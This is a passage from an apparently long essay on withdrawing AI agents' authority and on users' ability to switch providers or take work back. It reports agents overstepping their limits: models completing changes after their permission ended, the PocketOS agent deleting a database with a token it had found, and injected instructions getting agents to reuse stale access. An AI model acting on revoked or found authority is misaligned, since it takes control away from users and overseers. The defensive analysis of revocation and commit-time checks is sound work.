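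The study compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. Both finished all ten runs of one test. When the agent later tried to reuse the old access, PORTICO always blocked it and the other system always allowed it. In six other cases, a model received a malicious instruction to reuse old access, for example to change a file or contact an outside server. All six actions succeeded under the system without revocation, and none did under PORTICO.

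Agents completed fewer runs with PORTICO than with broader or longer-lasting access. On tasks that often required extra files, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed, broader list of permissions. On real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when access lasted for the whole task. Some contracts closed access too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again. When access was never extended, agents completed only 21% of the first set.

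PORTICO can withdraw only the access that passes through it. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a token it had found in an unrelated file, and revoking the agent's official permissions would have left that token working. A request that PORTICO has already allowed can still be in transit when access ends, so it needs another check just before it takes effect.

### Checking permission at the commit point

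*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) assigns that last check to the service that produces the effect. Under this "commit-time authorization", the service must confirm at the commit point that the permission is still valid, that it covers this exact action, and that the facts it depended on haven't changed.

A single permission must meet all of these conditions. Suppose a user approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and someone then updates the ticket to version 8. The user approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A careless check might let the change through because the version 7 approval is still valid and the version 8 approval matches the current version, even though the user no longer approves any change to version 8.

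Similar mismatches have occurred in real products. The paper lists 17 flaws, all since fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, the agent could do something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after the user had approved it. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so the list is weak evidence of how common such flaws are across products.

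The paper also tests whether models notice when permission changes. The models could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, and their instructions said so. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how often each model then completed the task without valid permission when nothing else checked it:

| Model | No signal | Received a notice | Could look up the status |
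|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some runs. The models aren't entirely to blame for the results in the first column, since they had no way to discover many of the changes. But a status tool helps only if the model uses it. GPT checked after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, and most of the others checked much less often.

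Software should tell agents when a user withdraws permission, since a notice clearly helps. But a notice can't replace a check by the service, because the user may withdraw permission after the agent last looks. When the service made this check, no unauthorized change went through. That result follows from the design, because the same rule determined which changes were blocked and which counted as unauthorized.

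Ordinary benchmarks can miss agents that act after their permission ends. In three customer-service tasks, permission ended just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the benchmark gave them full marks because it scored only the final state of the database.

### Two sub-agents and one spending limit

Suppose the host can't offer the new dates, so the main agent assigns the flight to one sub-agent and a hotel booking to another. The traveler has set a combined limit of $1,000. If each sub-agent may spend up to $1,000, they could spend $2,000 in total while both following their instructions. Giving each $500 would prevent this, but would also rule out a $600 flight with a $350 room.

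Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record that checks how much is left and reserves the money in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same dollars:

| Event | Left to reserve |
|---|---|
| The flight agent reserves $600 | $400 |
| The hotel agent asks for $450, and the record refuses | $400 |
| The hotel agent finds a cheaper room and reserves $350 | $50 |
| The flight agent sends its payment and gets no reply | $50 |
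| The traveler withdraws permission | $50 |

Agents can no longer add reservations to the record. The hotel agent hasn't sent its payment, so the software can cancel that reservation, which brings the amount left to $400. The software can't yet release the $600 reserved for the airline, because the airline may already have taken the money. If the traveler starts a new task under the same limit, that task has only $400 to spend until the airline confirms whether it took the payment. If the payment went through, the traveler will need a refund, and the airline may be entitled to rely on the agent's apparent authority.

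An idempotency key wouldn't fully protect the traveler here. It lets the airline recognize a repeat of the same request, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. If the agent picks a different flight, the airline sees a new purchase. The shared record would still block that purchase, since only $50 was left before the traveler withdrew and no new spending is allowed afterwards.

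New payment systems supply parts of this arrangement. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants verify an agent's identity. The paper also proposes a system that reserves money against a per-purchase limit and a total limit, then issues a single-use credential. If the hotel agent already holds such a credential, the software must cancel it or wait for it to expire before releasing the reserved $350.

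### What faster revocation costs

Short-lived tokens are the easiest way to limit how long an agent can keep acting after its authority is withdrawn. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol, described in *AIP* (2026), has no revocation checks and relies on tokens that last less than an hour. Either lifetime could be too long, because an agent can delete a database in nine seconds.

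| Design | When a withdrawal takes effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | When the current token expires | Frequent renewals, and work stops if one fails |
| Check with a central authority at every use | At the next request | A network delay each time, and an outage stops work |
| Check every token in the chain | At the next request, for the revoked agent and all those below it | A delay that grows with the length of the chain |
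| Access for one subtask only | Automatically, when the subtask ends | More unfinished tasks |
| No onward delegation without permission | No sooner, but there are fewer agents to reach | More questions for the user, or less help from specialized agents |
| Check at the commit point | Immediately before the effect | Every service has to support it |

The check at the commit point takes little time where a service supports it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole process took about 50 milliseconds, and the program that selected a valid permission added less than one millisecond on average.

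Withdrawing approval is harder when one company records it and another sells the ticket, since neither can check the approval and issue the ticket in one step. The proposed solution is a single-use pass for the exact purchase the user approved. The pass can still work after the user withdraws approval, so it needs to expire quickly, but not so quickly that legitimate purchases fail. When sixteen workers acted on separate items and the services ran on two cloud machines, 96.75% of actions finished within a limit of 100 milliseconds, and all finished within 300. On a slower desktop setup, almost none finished within 100.

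For a traveler, even a pass that lasts ten seconds would be a large improvement on a token that lasts an hour. A short-lived token is enough for an agent that reads public timetables, because it does little harm if it keeps reading for five minutes after the traveler disconnects it. But payments, cancellations and messages justify a fresh check at the commit point. If the service can't complete that check, it should refuse the action, even though the traveler may lose a good fare when the approval system is down.

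## Changing provider and taking the work back

Suppose every safeguard works. The traveler presses Stop, the agent's access ends, and the airline refuses its next request. But the traveler still needs to move the trip by a week. If they have no other agent and no longer know how to rebook a flight, they will probably switch the same agent back on, regardless of why they stopped it.

### Exit and voice

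In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a firm or organization that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to improve things by complaining, which he called voice.

A customer who leaves (exit) costs the provider revenue and doesn't have to explain or argue. A complaint (voice) gives the provider more information, but the provider can safely ignore it if the customer can't leave. Crane's post about PocketOS, an example of voice, drew millions of views before Railway extended its undo window. Most users can't reach that many people, so they depend more on being able to leave. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

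Users can leave an agent only if they have an alternative and can switch to it at a tolerable cost. Suppose setting up a new agent would take the traveler a day, which they value at $200, and they expect to use an agent for another year. Their current agent could then be worth almost $17 a month less to them than a rival before switching became worthwhile. If a good export tool cut the cost of switching to $30, that gap would fall to $2.50 a month. Easier switching therefore also helps people who never switch, because the provider has to treat them better to keep them.

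### What has to move

A new agent needs more than a list of the user's tastes:

| What the old agent has | Example | What should happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The traveler's partner can't fly on Fridays | Copy it, after the user has checked it |
| Preferences and rules | "Ask me before spending more than $50" | Copy the wording, and set any enforced limits again |
| Credentials | A mailbox login, a stored card | Don't copy them: issue new ones and revoke the old |
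| Logs | When the user said stop, and when the agent paid | Save a copy outside both services |
| Unfinished tasks | A held seat, a refund that hasn't arrived | Hand over reference numbers, deadlines and the status of each request |

Memory is the part of switching that current services handle best, though the process is rather improvised. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old service, requesting a list of everything it has stored about them. They paste the list into Claude, which extracts the key information. The prompt also requests confirmation that the list is complete, but users can't easily check this. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so a traveler's dislike of early flights could be lost.

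Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar prompt and lets users upload their full chat history as a file of up to 5 GB. Google may use the imported chats to train its models, so moving them also discloses them to another company. Users need access to the old service to export their chats, and ChatGPT's export file can take up to seven days to arrive, according to TechCabal's *4 easy steps to move your ChatGPT memory to Claude*.

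Neither company's guide describes a way to transfer credentials or unfinished tasks. Rules can be copied as text, but a spending limit that the old software enforced then becomes a written instruction in the new agent's memory. An agent can break such an instruction, as the Replit and PocketOS cases showed.

In the EU, Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain the personal data they provided to a company in a commonly used, machine-readable format, and to have the company send it directly to another where technically feasible. This right to data portability applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a service records as people use it, but not what it infers from that data. A saved instruction would normally be covered, but an agent's inference that the traveler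 is "anxious about money" probably wouldn't. The article doesn't oblige the new provider to accept the data. Google's import tool is unavailable in the European Economic Area, where the GDPR applies, and in Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants from Google, OpenAI, Visa and other organizations discussed what such agents would need. One takeaway was that consumers must be able to switch between agents "seamlessly". Current arrangements are far from allowing this.

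When a user changes provider, the order of the steps matters. A user who distrusts an agent that is booking them a flight should first withdraw its access to their mailbox and card, which shouldn't prevent them from exporting its memory. They can then save the logs, ask the airline about any pending request and authorize the new agent. If both agents have access at once, they may both buy the ticket. The user should close the old account last, because the export depends on it.

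### Do people lose the skill?

A user could also leave by doing the task themselves, if they still can. The best-known evidence that people lose skills to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. It compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

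The study wasn't randomized, and other things changed at the same time. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the secondary measures did not decline significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. That objection is weaker for the average number of adenomas found per procedure, which fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

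A newer trial followed doctors after the AI had gone. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors in Norway perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
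| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors, who were still using AI on other days, may have experienced a temporary effect that fades once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the AI hadn't improved their results. In both studies the doctors still did the whole procedure themselves, so neither shows what happens to someone who hands a task over completely.

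Experiments with programmers come closer to delegation. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people write one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
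|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Taking back AI-assisted code was harder than returning to one's own, but easier than taking over a stranger's. The disadvantage looks modest on these small tasks, where participants saved ten minutes of writing, then took thirty seconds longer to check the code and missed slightly more errors. The difference may be larger with agents, which write much more code with less involvement from the user. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent remembered and understood their code much less well than students who used a chatbot.

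People may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The group with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where both researchers worked on the study. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person needs to notice an agent's mistakes.

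How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable people may have asked better questions. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a similar pattern in a trial with about a thousand school students. An ordinary AI tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that guided students without simply giving answers did less harm. The paper's 2026 account attributes the difference to the design of the tool, since both versions used the same model.

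Even fifteen minutes of using AI can affect what people do next. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. They solved 57% of those problems, against 74% for people who never had the assistant. This experiment had probably kept more weak participants in the AI group, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% in a larger experiment that fixed this. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so a likelier explanation is that the AI group had practiced less and had come to expect quick answers, and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right.

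### Able but unwilling

People who could still do a task themselves often don't want to. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers by having them do some tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so they probably still knew how to program without AI.

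In a diary study by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, ten heavy users in South Korea went without AI chatbots for four working days. They put tasks off, worked overtime and felt awkward about asking colleagues for help, though some found that help better than the chatbot's. Several also understood their work more clearly and felt more strongly that it was their own. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The researchers had recruited people who depended on AI, so these experiences may be unusually strong. Participants also saw AI as a requirement for keeping up with everyone else. Someone in that position may be able to do the work by hand, but not at the speed an employer now expects.

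Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a registry of AI outages with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to about two-thirds of its usual level, then rebounded on the third day after it. Programs already in use kept trading normally. Many developers apparently waited for the service to return instead of writing the code by hand or switching to a rival, although the blockchain can't show who used which service. Waiting a few days is reasonable during an outage, but it doesn't help someone who wants to leave a provider for good.

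Long use doesn't always create dependence. Wu cites a study of customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. They kept their faster pace when the assistant went down, presumably because they had learned from it.

### Surgeons, pilots and accountants

Personal skill can't be a general condition of valid consent. Patients validly consent to surgery they couldn't perform, and even one who went to medical school can't remove her own appendix. This is the obvious reply to the argument that users who can't manage without an agent no longer consent freely, because they will agree to whatever keeps it running.

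Airline passengers have fewer options, since they can neither fly the plane nor get off during the flight. But they knew this when they boarded, the flight ends in a few hours, and the pilot has no control over their bank accounts. An agent with open-ended access to someone's mailbox and payment card has none of these limits unless somebody sets them.

Changing agent providers is most like changing accountants. Most clients couldn't do the accountant's work, but they can take their books to someone else. Suppose the accountant refuses to return the books unless the client signs up for another year, and the client signs. The client is as skilled as before, but the consent is doubtful because the accountant got it by threatening to keep the client's property. An agent provider that withheld a user's records to stop them from leaving would be doing much the same.

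Consent doesn't always require an alternative. If an island has only one surgeon, a patient with appendicitis can still validly consent to an operation. The surgeon didn't cause the illness or the shortage, and would be wrong to exploit either. But without an alternative, the patient depends heavily on the surgeon's good conduct, which licensing and professional duties help to secure. Users of AI agents have much less such protection, so being able to leave matters more to them.

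For most delegated tasks, having a usable alternative matters more than being able to do the task oneself. A traveler who has never booked a flight but can call a human travel agent is freer to stop using an AI agent than a programmer who would need twenty hours to do two hours' work. The alternative must be acceptable to the user, but it doesn't have to be as good or as cheap as the AI agent.

A user's skill still matters in deciding when to leave, because someone who can't recognize bad work has no reason to look for another provider. Patients have the same problem with surgeons and rely on second opinions and hospital reviews. A user could ask another agent to check the first one's work, but two agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

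The alternative also has to be available in time. A data export that takes a week won't help a traveler whose held seat expires tonight. When a user stops an agent, the provider should immediately give them a short handover note that another agent or a human could work from. For the trip, it would list the bookings made and cancelled, their reference numbers, when the seat hold expires, any unconfirmed payments, and what the agent has told the host.
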